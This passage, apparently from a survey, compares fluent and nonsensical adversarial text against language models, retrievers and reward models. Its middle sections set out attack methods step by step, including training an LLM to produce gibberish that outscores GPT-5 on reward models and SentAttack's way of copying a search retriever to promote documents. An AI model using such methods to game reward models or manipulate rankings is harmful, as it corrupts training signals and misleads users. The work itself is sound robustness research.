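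TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews (the MR dataset) from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six, starting with the words that most affected BERT's prediction. With randomly chosen words, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

Jin and colleagues considered the results fluent. On a scale from 1 to 5, human judges gave the altered film reviews 4.01 for grammar, compared with 4.22 for the originals. But the judges rated texts one at a time and were not asked whether an edit had introduced a mistake. The constraints were also loose enough that they weakened the attack only a little. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check, BERT's accuracy under attack fell only from 11.5% to 6.2% on the film reviews and from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI.

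Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler, with higher similarity thresholds and the LanguageTool grammar checker. It succeeded on under 20% of texts in every dataset, compared with over 80% for the original. They then removed one constraint at a time. The table gives success rates against BERT in percent. IMDB and Yelp contain longer reviews, and MNLI is similar to SNLI but more varied.

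| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Stricter version | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| No grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| No sentence-similarity limit | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| No word-similarity limit | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

Removing the grammar checker raised attack success by only 0.5 to 1.8 points, compared with 42 to 73 points for removing the limit on word similarity. Most of the lost success therefore comes from the requirement to preserve meaning.

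The last row suggests that the grammar checker has little effect on attack success even without the limits on word similarity, which could already have blocked most ungrammatical swaps. Those attacks had no similarity limit but still had to pass the grammar checker, and on IMDB they succeeded slightly more often than ordinary TextFooler. The checker, LanguageTool, is a weak test of fluency, though. It would probably accept "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and Morris and colleagues note that it has trouble with the MR reviews because they are all in lower case. The experiment shows that attackers can avoid detectable grammar errors with little loss of success, but it doesn't measure how much they would lose by having to write text that a person finds natural.

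Under the strict constraints on MR, a more extensive search did not restore the lost success rate, apparently because few edits were acceptable. A genetic algorithm used more than 4,400 queries per review and succeeded on 12.0% of reviews, while TextFooler's search used 27 per review and succeeded on 10.6%.

The paper's figures for grammar errors measure different things. The 50% for TextFooler is the share of altered texts with more errors than their originals. Across the five datasets in the table, that share ranged from 20.1% for MNLI to 61.2% for Yelp and averaged 37.8%, which is probably the source of the 38% in the abstract. The paper also reports that the altered texts had 39% more errors, but this is the increase in the total number of errors, not the share of texts with errors.

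Stricter constraints also changed how the altered texts affected models trained on them. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's outputs to BERT's training data, the model's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on MR with five training runs for each dataset and found no significant change in robustness, whether they added TextFooler's 7,382 examples or the 825 from the stricter version. Because their results varied a good deal between runs, they suggest that the earlier improvement may have come from a single lucky run. The model's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly with TextFooler's examples and rose slightly with the stricter ones.

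An attack that uses more context to choose its replacement words can succeed more often and make fewer grammar errors. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% on every model and dataset tested, with a grammar error rate at least 30% below TextFooler's. It also acknowledges that some of the replacements are not synonyms, so part of the improvement may again come from changing the text's meaning.

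Allowing an attack more queries can also make its text more fluent. *LBA* (2026) tested an existing word-replacement attack, HQA-Attack, against BERT with different limits on the number of queries. On one dataset, raising the limit from tight to moderate lowered the perplexity of the attack's texts from 344 to 229 and the share of changed words from 25% to 16%.

### Why the cost varies

The table below gives the more fluent attack's damage as a percentage of the less fluent attack's. Damage means the fall in exact match or accuracy for T3 and the triggers, and the success rate for the other two.

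| Comparison | Damage kept |
|---|---|
| T3 on SQuAD, sentence version against word version | 62–68% |
| Eight-word triggers on film reviews, natural against original | 84–93% |
| Eight-word triggers on SNLI, natural against original | 93–100% |
| Unrelated texts judged as paraphrases, natural against unconstrained | 91–101% |
| Unrelated texts in document search (top 10), natural against unconstrained | 25% |
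| Unrelated texts in summarising (ranked first), natural against unconstrained | 31% |
| Strict word replacement, with grammar checker against without | 80–93% |

Requiring fluency reduces the damage only slightly when the words that mislead the model also occur in ordinary phrases. An SNLI model that associates "no" with contradiction will respond to "there is no" about as strongly as to a nonsense string. The reduction is large when few fluent texts would work, as with a narrow search query whose words the attacker may not use, or when the added text has to outscore strong competitors. It also depends on the tool that writes the text. T3's sentence version could adjust only one vector per sentence and did less damage than AddSent's crowdworkers, so its 62–68% reflects the method as much as the use of fluent English.

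Large language models have since made fluent text easy to produce. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) used one to rewrite texts until misinformation detectors misjudged them. The successful rewrites had average perplexities between 73 and 111, lower than the originals' 207. In *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on document search, the altered documents scored 0.81 on a measure of how well one sentence follows another, compared with 0.82 for natural documents. Attack text can now match ordinary text on automatic measures, but these figures don't measure how much more damage nonsense would have done to the same systems.

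None of these experiments measures the full difference between the two 2017 attacks. T3's word version produces clumsy English rather than a jumble of words, and the natural triggers don't have to avoid contradicting a paragraph. Unlike AddAny's strings, a fluent distractor can't reuse every word of the question, however good the program that writes it, so on SQuAD requiring fluency may well reduce the damage by more than the 32–38% that T3's results suggest.

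## Nonsense and fluent distractors in large language models

The question-answering models of 2017 selected their answers from the words in a paragraph, so every word an attacker added became a possible answer. A large language model (LLM) writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can leave out the added text altogether. Whether nonsense still does more damage than fluent text depends mainly on whether a program has searched for text that harms the particular model. Without such a search, nonsense does little damage, and fluent text on a related subject does more. Nonsense optimised by a search can still be very damaging, but few experiments optimise fluent text in the same way.

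### Related, random and nonsensical passages

Many systems that answer questions with an LLM use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever, a program that scores passages by their similarity to the question, picks some from a large collection, and the LLM reads them along with the question. Some of these passages will be about the right subject but won't contain the answer. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice et al., 2024) compares the damage from such passages with the damage from randomly picked ones.

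One of their questions is who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in Star Wars, before Han Solo. In the correct passage, Solo wins the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game. In a related passage, he loses it to thieves and later gets it back. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, wrongly answered "Han Solo" when the prompt included related passages, but correctly answered "Lando Calrissian" when it included random passages about a novelist and the history of Android.

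They ran this test on 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google. The table gives Llama 2's accuracy in percent when the correct passage came last, next to the question:

| Added passages | Related | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Related passages lowered accuracy by up to 19 points. A few random passages also did some harm, but with 14 of them Llama 2 scored slightly higher than with the correct passage alone. Among three other small models, eight random passages raised MPT's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.1% but lowered Falcon's from 43.3% to 37.0% and Phi-2's from 44.4% to 42.6%. In all four models, accuracy was lower with eight related passages than with eight random ones.

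The position of the correct passage also mattered. When it came first, far from the question, 18 random passages lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 34.7%, and 18 related ones lowered it to 23.5%.

The paper's best-known claim is that random documents can improve accuracy by up to 35%. This comes from a more realistic test, in which the retriever chose the passages and might miss the correct one. With four retrieved passages, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly. Adding 15 random Wikipedia passages raised that to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or about 35% of the original score.

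Cuconasu and colleagues then replaced the random Wikipedia passages with posts from the discussion site Reddit, and with nonsensical sentences made of random words. These are Llama 2's scores when the retriever supplied one passage:

| Added documents | Wikipedia passages | Reddit posts | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 19.0 | 18.6 |
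| 10 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 18 | 20.7 | 22.4 | 21.8 |

This is a rare direct comparison between fluent text and nonsense where neither was found by searching for an effective attack, and the nonsense did less harm. One Wikipedia passage lowered Llama 2's score by about three points, while one document of random words did not lower it. Grammar may explain this difference less well than the many names and dates in an encyclopedia passage, which look like answers. Reddit posts are also written in sentences, and they did no harm either.

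### Why random passages seemed to help

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the main experiments in which nonsense seemed to help a model answer questions. They got nearly the same numbers, but showed that much of the benefit came from the settings used.

The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The program cut every answer off after 15 tokens. It also sent the prompt as plain text, without the chat format that the models had seen in training. Mazuryk and colleagues used the chat format, raised the limit to 100 tokens and removed both the length instruction and the "NO-RES" option. The table gives accuracy with the correct passage next to the question, either alone or after 14 random passages:

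| Model | Original prompt, alone | Original prompt, 14 random | Revised prompt, alone | Revised prompt, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Under the original prompt, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs without random passages were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and nearly all of those counted as wrong. Adding random passages somehow made it stop writing placeholders, which seems to explain why its score rose by 53 points. With the revised prompt it did not have this problem, and random passages lowered its score by about two points.

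The 15-token limit could make random passages look either helpful or harmful. When Mazuryk and colleagues added the chat format but kept the limit, 14 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 9.1% to 22.9% and lowered Llama 3's from 67.5% to 35.2%. In both cases, the limit had cut off many of the wrong answers. Llama 2, for example, would begin with a phrase like "Here is the answer for doc" and run out of tokens before answering.

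With the revised prompt, random passages lowered the five models' scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Results were less consistent with another prompt, which allowed answers expressing uncertainty. Adding 14 random passages raised Qwen2.5's score by about two points but lowered Llama 2's by five. Random text therefore appears to be a weak distractor, and there is little reason to think it helps in general.

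Mazuryk and colleagues did not test related passages with the revised prompt, or test random words at all. Related passages probably still do more harm than random passages, because they give the model a plausible wrong answer. But the same settings may partly explain the size of the gap in the 2024 results.

### Long contexts

A fluent context can make a question harder even when it contains no wrong answer, because the relevant fact no longer stands out. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) placed the same key facts in a long coherent text and in a long essay on an unrelated subject. A version of Qwen2.5 built for long inputs did worse with the coherent text. The gap was 7.9% on simple retrieval and reached 28.3% and 88.9% on harder tasks. The paper attributes the gap to the model using the break in subject in the unrelated essay as a shortcut to the facts.

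*Haystack Engineering* (2025) kept the passages the same and changed their order. Some models, including the Gemma 3 family, did better with the passages in the retriever's ranked order than in random order, and the benefit grew with context length. Others showed no consistent pattern or did worse. Both experiments used whole, readable passages, so they measure the effect of an incoherent collection of texts, not of ungrammatical sentences.

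### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

School mathematics problems are useful for studying distractors because each has one correct answer, and an irrelevant sentence can fit in naturally. In a made-up example, a baker sells 40 loaves on Friday and 25 on Saturday, 6 of Saturday's loaves are slightly burnt, and the question is how many loaves he sells in total. The burnt loaves don't affect the total, so the answer is 65, but a model that tends to use every number might subtract 6 and answer 59.

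Mirzadeh and colleagues inserted clauses like this into problems based on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) recounts that accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and that Mirzadeh's team concluded that LLMs match patterns instead of reasoning.

Later tests also found large drops, although these too used models that have since been overtaken:

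- *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) added between 1 and 15 irrelevant statements to each problem. On problems that need five steps, the share of steps that Grok-3-Beta got right fell from 43% with one statement to 19% with fifteen. All six models in the test got worse as the number rose, and they got worse faster on problems with more steps.
- *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on problems in Bangla for grades 6 to 8. Two distractors lowered the accuracy of each by about 20%.
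- *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to prompts with 16 worked examples. On the harder problems, only the smallest of the Llama 2 models clearly got worse.

An irrelevant clause in a mathematics problem isn't always a fair test of whether a model can ignore distractors. Numbers in school exercises usually appear for a reason, so if an exercise mentions burnt loaves, a careful student might decide that they can't be sold. A model that made the same mistake would be misreading the author's intention. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by instructing the model to ignore everything between two markers and allowing the attacker to write only there.

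These tests show that fluent distractors can do a lot of damage without a search, but they include no nonsense for comparison.

### A search for short nonsense prefixes

The closest recent equivalent of AddAny also uses mathematics problems. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, searched separately for every problem and every model, as AddAny does, but they used gradients and put only three or five tokens in front of the problem. For a problem *x*, a correct answer *a* and a chosen wrong answer *b*, the search looks for the prefix *t* that maximises

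P(*b* | *t* + *x*) − P(*a* | *t* + *x*)

The search works much like the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues, and it stops once the model gives a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of model. Two of them write out their reasoning in words before they answer. The other five do *latent reasoning*, which means that they carry out the intermediate steps as a short series of vectors and write only the answer. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, in percent:

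| Model | Reasoning | No prefix | 3 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | In words | 40.7 | 30.2 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | In words | 77.3 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| CODI | Latent | 56.0 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| SIM-CoT | Latent | 42.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| PCCoT | Latent | 48.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| CoLaR | Latent | 27.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| RoT | Latent | 24.3 | 8.0 | 4.2 |

Five tokens did about as much damage to the models that reason in latent space as AddAny's ten words did to the reading-comprehension models of 2017. The models that reason in words lost only 15 or 16 points. On MultiArith, an easier set of problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 98% to 95%.

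CODI is built on the same Llama model as in the first row, so the difference between those two rows must come mainly from how the models reason. Writing out steps may let a model return to the problem after a bad start. It may also just make the search harder, because the answer comes only after a long text that can change with every prefix. If so, a better search could do more damage to the models that write out their steps, too.

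In the same study, Chen and colleagues also tested a fluent attack, which put an irrelevant sentence containing a number before each problem. They drew the sentences from a fixed list and counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right with every sentence. As the number of tries grew, the latent models lost accuracy faster with these sentences than with random five-token prefixes. Without a search, fluent text was therefore again the stronger distractor. The number in each sentence probably matters more than the grammar, because random tokens seldom contain anything a model could use in a calculation.

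None of these studies runs an AddAny-style search against a frontier model of 2026. The two models here that reason in words have 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems. Fixed nonsense strings reversed many of the answers given by Jev, a commercial model, so nonsense can still work outside the laboratory. But Jev returns probabilities, which make a search much easier.

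### Gibberish that scores higher than GPT-5's answers

The best evidence that nonsense found by search can mislead recent models comes from *reward models*. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, which is meant to reflect how much people would like it. Developers use these scores to train LLMs, making their high-scoring responses more likely. If nonsense can get a high score, training may reinforce the wrong responses.

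Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained one LLM to attack a reward model. An LLM normally writes fluent text, so they needed a way to make it search among nonsense. Their method uses the fact that a model handles every token as a number:

1. The attacking LLM writes an ordinary response, which is a list of token numbers.
2. A fixed table changes what the numbers stand for. In one version, the program looks them up in another model's vocabulary, where number 5,000 might be "Concat" instead of "river". In the other version, it shuffles the vocabulary at random once and keeps that order.
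3. The reward model scores the resulting gibberish.
4. Training makes the token choices behind high-scoring gibberish more likely, and the process repeats.

For each prompt, the attacking LLM writes eight responses, and the training compares them with each other. If *R* is the score of one response, its *advantage* is

advantage = (*R* − mean score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

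A response that scores 30 in a group with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5 has an advantage of 2, so its tokens become more likely. The attack needs only the scores, not the reward model's parameters.

Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. They compared every response with an answer to the same prompt by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. One of the two reward models they attacked, built on Llama, ranked first on a standard test of reward models.

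| Response | Llama-based model, mean score | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based model, mean score | Beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, other model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

In the best case, all 800 gibberish responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers. One prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

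Random tokens scored far below real answers, so the reward models do not give high scores to all nonsense. The shuffled vocabulary does not explain the result either, because gibberish drawn from it before training had a mean score of −18.2 and beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time. Training changed only which tokens the attacker chose.

But the comparison with GPT-5 has the same weakness as the comparison between AddAny and AddSent. The attacker had 512 scores to learn from at every training step, while GPT-5 wrote its answers without trying to score well on this reward model. Fluent text from an attacker with the same training might also have scored well above 17.5. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a model to write readable text that exploits reward models, but they did not run it for comparison. Their result shows that meaningless text can score very well, but not that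 nonsense is the best way to get a high score.

The attack also depends on long responses. Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses for the Llama-based model, in the version that used the other model's vocabulary. The mean score stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 between 1,792 and the full 2,048 tokens. They attribute the jump to length, but truncating a response also removes its ending, and the search may have found an ending that works especially well, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

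### Readable and unreadable swaps with the same search

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used the same amount of search for more readable edits as for less readable ones. They attacked three kinds of text-scoring model: a retriever, a reward model and a *reranker*, which re-sorts the passages a retriever has found more carefully.

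The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until the retriever or reranker ranks it first, or edits a bad response until the reward model scores it higher than a good one. The first of three attacks uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, whether or not they fit the sentence. The second uses a masked language model to find words that suit the context. The third makes crude changes, such as deleting a letter or repeating a word. All three can try 256 candidates at each step for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 candidates per text.

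Tamber and colleagues also inserted whole sentences without searching for them. They put a random, unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good response and counted a success whenever the score rose. In another test, they inserted the search query itself into an irrelevant passage and counted a success if the passage then ranked first. The table gives success rates in percent, with the average number of steps in brackets:

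| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided swaps | 100 (16) | 97.9 (62) | 95.3 (94) |
| More readable swaps | 100 (34) | 93.8 (88) | 99.3 (49) |
| Crude edits | 99.7 (63) | 94.2 (122) | 93.3 (98) |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 31.2 | 21.1 | 2.3 |
| Query inserted | 4.3 | 3.1 | – |

With this much search, nearly every swapping attack succeeds, so the number of steps is more informative than the success rate. Against the retriever, readable swaps took about twice as many steps as gradient-guided ones. Against the reward model, readable swaps took about half as many steps and succeeded more often. Requiring each word to suit its context therefore made the attack harder against two of the three models, but not against the reward model.

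A passage with dozens of swaps may well read badly even if each replacement suits its context. Some successful attacks may also not be scoring mistakes, since a word that fits the context could correct an error in a bad response, which would then deserve a higher score. Gradient-guided swaps are less likely to make such corrections.

The tests for success differ too much to rank the two attacks directly, although the inserted sentences look weaker. A random sentence, chosen without any search, only has to raise a score slightly, whereas a swapped passage has to rank above every competitor. It is still odd that an unrelated sentence raises a relevant passage's score in almost a third of cases.

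Tamber and colleagues then trained the models on altered texts, penalizing them whenever an altered text outscored its original. The training mostly protected against the kind of alteration it used. For the reward model, training on gradient-guided swaps lowered the success rate of those swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%. Readable swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time, though they needed 76 steps instead of 49. For the reranker, training on inserted content lowered the success rate of random sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, while training on gradient-guided swaps left it at 21.8%.

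Combining the training methods worked best overall. The reward model's failure rate fell to 64.7% under gradient-guided swaps and 0.03% under inserted sentences, though readable swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time and took 83 steps. The combined training hardly changed the models' accuracy on ordinary texts. It also helped when the researchers used the reward model to train an LLM. Another LLM, acting as judge, preferred the result in 46% of comparisons and preferred an LLM trained with the ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%, with the rest ties.

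If grammar were the weak point, a model that had learned to resist nonsensical swaps should still be easy to fool with fluent ones, and this is roughly what happened. But the two kinds of swap also use different replacement words, so the training may have covered only some of those words.

### A fluent attack on document search

A fluent attacker can also succeed by adding relevant text. *SentAttack* promotes a document that a search system would normally rank too low for anyone to see. The attacker sees only the top ten results for each query, with no scores. The attack works in these steps:

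1. Send many queries to the system, then send the documents it returns as new queries, and train a copy of the retriever on the results.
2. Collect documents that rank well for the target query and pick five that represent different groups among them.
3. Join each of the five to the document that the attacker wants to promote.
4. Use the copy's gradients to replace important words with synonyms, and keep the version that best meets the goal.

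For an altered document *d*, a target query *q* and a relevant document *c*, the search minimises

0.4 × distance(*d*, *c*)² + 0.6 × (1 − similarity(*d*, *q*))

where the copy of the retriever turns each text into a vector, and both measures compare those vectors. The table shows how often an attack brought a document into the top ten, in percent, depending on where it had ranked before:

| Attack | Rank 101–200 | Rank 201–1,000 | Below 1,000 |
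|---|---|---|---|
| Query words put into the document | 37.8 | 27.2 | 15.1 |
| PRADA, an earlier word-replacement attack | 28.4 | 18.5 | 11.2 |
| MCARA, an earlier attack on retrievers | 43.5 | 28.1 | 24.4 |
| SentAttack, joined document only | 27.4 | 15.8 | 4.5 |
| SentAttack, synonyms only | 47.2 | 32.8 | 15.6 |
| SentAttack, complete | 55.4 | 51.9 | 34.9 |

The attack in the first row overwrites part of the document with words from the query, starting at a random place. It uses no search, and the result is usually ungrammatical, yet it did better than PRADA. Much of AddAny's effect came from the words of the question, and here too such words make up for a lack of search. The complete SentAttack did better still, so fluent text found through a good search was more effective than nonsense produced without one.

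Part of that success may reflect correct ranking by the search system. The attack attaches a whole document on the right subject, so the altered text does contain relevant information. But joining the documents alone worked only 4.5% of the time for documents that started below rank 1,000.

SentAttack becomes less effective when its synonyms must be closer to the original words. It normally accepts a synonym whose similarity to the original word is at least 0.8. On a second dataset of shorter passages, raising that limit to 0.9 lowered the share of targets that reached the top 1,000 from 64.7% to 38.4%. As with the stricter version of TextFooler, the drop can't be attributed to fluency alone, because a higher limit preserves meaning as well as fluency. At the usual limit, GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of SentAttack's altered documents at 3.77 out of 5, about the same as MCARA's 3.81, using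 a sample of 32 for each attack.

SentAttack was almost as effective when it worked on a copy of the retriever. On a mixed set of documents, it brought 35.2% into the top ten, compared with 38.8% when it could use the real retriever's gradients. AddAny did much worse when it worked on a copy of BERT. SentAttack probably held up better because a document that contains relevant text should score well with almost any retriever.

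## What the results show about word order, grammar and meaning

AddAny may seem to show that language models match words and ignore syntax, the grammatical structure of a sentence. The argument is that a reader who understood the paragraph would not change an answer because of a string that makes no claim, so the model, which did change its answer, can't have understood the paragraph. The strings that work best are full of the question's words in no grammatical order, so, on this argument, the model must be matching words without regard to their order.

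This argument proves less than it seems to, because AddAny can try thousands of strings to find one that works. Its success shows that nearly every question has a damaging string, but gives little evidence of how the model reads an ordinary sentence. A model could use grammar whenever it reads normal English and still fail on a few odd strings. Word order can also matter within those strings, as it did in the "when" trigger of Wallace and colleagues. To find out what models do with order, grammar and meaning, researchers have to vary each directly.

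### Shuffled sentences

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, trained six models on MNLI, a dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs like those in SNLI. They made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, moving every word of both sentences to a new position. One premise is about boats within feet of fashionable bars and restaurants, and its hypothesis is "There are boats close to bars and restaurants". The shuffled hypothesis was "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and RoBERTa still labelled the pair as entailment.

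For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 shuffled versions. That figure sounds damning but means very little, because a model that guessed among the three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries (1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰). A more useful figure is the average share of shuffled versions that got the correct label, counting only pairs that the model had labelled correctly in their normal order. It would be 100% for a model that ignored order and about 33% for one that guessed. These are the results in percent:

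| Model | Accuracy, normal order | Shuffled versions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 90.6 | 70.7 |
| BART, large | 90.2 | 68.9 |
| DistilBERT | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 66.2 | 80.0 |
| InferSent (recurrent) | 65.8 | 84.2 |
| ConvNet (convolutional) | 63.1 | 77.3 |

All six models relied heavily on the words alone, but none ignored their order completely. The two most accurate models were also the most sensitive to shuffling, so their use of word order may partly explain their higher accuracy.

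RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT also accepted a shuffled version more often when its words were next to the parts of speech that usually surround them, such as a noun beside an adjective. The three older models did not show this pattern. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the newer models may partly reconstruct a sentence from what they have learned about each word's usual neighbours.

Two experts in this kind of task labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because the researchers had chosen shuffled pairs it labelled correctly. A fairer comparison uses the half of the sample that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly in normal order. The better expert scored 64.9% on that half, not far below RoBERTa's 70.7% average over all shuffled versions of such pairs, and the other expert scored 41.1%. At least one person could therefore often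 find the right label from the words without their normal order.

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021), Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar scrambled only the hypothesis. One of their hypotheses, sorted alphabetically, reads "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". Crowdworkers called about 94% of sorted or shuffled sentences meaningless, compared with 8% of the originals. RoBERTa kept its original label for 79% of the sorted MNLI hypotheses, with an average confidence of about 95%. When the hypothesis was the premise with its words in alphabetical order, RoBERTa labelled 90.5% of pairs as entailment.

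Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model should choose a label at random for such input and have low confidence in it. The first requirement seems too strict, because someone who has to label jumbled text can reasonably guess from its words, as Sinha's better expert apparently did. High confidence is harder to defend, and RoBERTa was about as confident in its answers to jumbled text as in its answers to normal English.

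### Tasks that can be solved without word order

A model that labels a shuffled sentence correctly may have learned that order rarely matters for the task. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested this on six tasks from GLUE, a widely used set of language tests. They took BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another BERT-type model, and trained each one on every task. They kept only the examples that a model answered correctly, half from each of the two labels, and changed one sentence in each example. Accuracy was therefore 100% before the change, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows how often the models still gave the original label, in percent:

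| Task | Words shuffled | Three-word chunks shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 |
| RTE: does one text entail another? | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| QQP: do two Quora questions mean the same? | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| MRPC: do two news sentences mean the same? | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| SST-2: is the film review positive? | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
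| QNLI: does the passage answer the question? | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

Pham and colleagues turn each accuracy *p* into a word-order sensitivity score:

sensitivity = (100 − *p*) / (100 − 50)

The score is 0 if shuffling changes no answers and 1 if shuffling reduces the model to the level of guessing. For shuffled words, it ranges from 0.21 on QNLI to 0.99 on CoLA.

The CoLA result is the most informative. The models correctly classified nearly every shuffled sentence as ungrammatical, and their accuracy was close to 50% only because half of the original sentences had been grammatical. The same pretrained networks can detect broken word order very well when the task requires it, but training on the other five tasks did little to reward that ability.

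The main reply to the claim that models ignore syntax is that some test items can be answered without it. "The film's performances are thrilling" is a positive review in any order, so a model that still classifies it as positive after shuffling has made no mistake. Many SQuAD questions have a similar weakness. Results on shuffled text may therefore reflect the tests as much as the models.

The noun swaps show that this reply doesn't account for all of the results. Swapping two nouns turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", which has the same words but a different meaning. Half of the Quora pairs were labelled "not duplicate", and a swap would rarely make that label wrong. Even if the models kept every one of those labels, an overall figure of 86.9% means that they still called at least 74% of the altered duplicates duplicates.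 Some swaps, as in "cats and dogs", probably didn't change the meaning, but it is unlikely that this was true of three quarters of them.

### Questions cut down to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words instead of moving them. Their method, *input reduction*, first ranks the words much as TextFooler does, by how far the probability of the model's answer *y* to a question *x* falls when a word is missing:

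importance of word *i* = P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *x* without word *i*)

The program estimates each word's importance from gradients, deletes the least important word and repeats the process as long as the answer stays exactly the same. It keeps up to five partly reduced versions at a time to find the shortest one.

One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The program reduced it to the single word "did". DrQA, a recurrent question-answering model, still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the dataset, the reduced questions averaged 2.27 words. Crowdworkers scored 80.6% F1 on a sample of the full questions and 31.7% on the reduced ones. They chose the reduced questions over ones with randomly deleted words only 53.7% of the time.

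Word matching can't explain an answer to "did", because there is almost nothing to match. It seems more likely that the model picks whichever part of the paragraph looks most like an answer. Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to training that rewards a model for being sure of the right answer and never shows it a question that has no right answer. Models from earlier stages of training behaved much the same way, so overtraining does not seem to be the cause.

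The method does not show that the model ignores the deleted words when it reads the full question. In another example, the paragraph says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The program deleted "Broncos" first, and the model still answered "Stanford University" with a confidence of about 0.9. No other word in the question tells the two teams apart, but the model might still have answered "San Jose State" if the question had named the Panthers. Replacing a name is a better test of whether the model takes it into account, because replacement changes what the question asks, while deletion only removes information.

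### Questions that change meaning while the answer stays the same

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) attacked the large version of BERT by replacing words in the question while keeping it mostly fluent. Undersensitivity, also called overstability, is the failure to change an answer when the meaning has changed. The model was trained on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that lets a model reply that a question has no answer.

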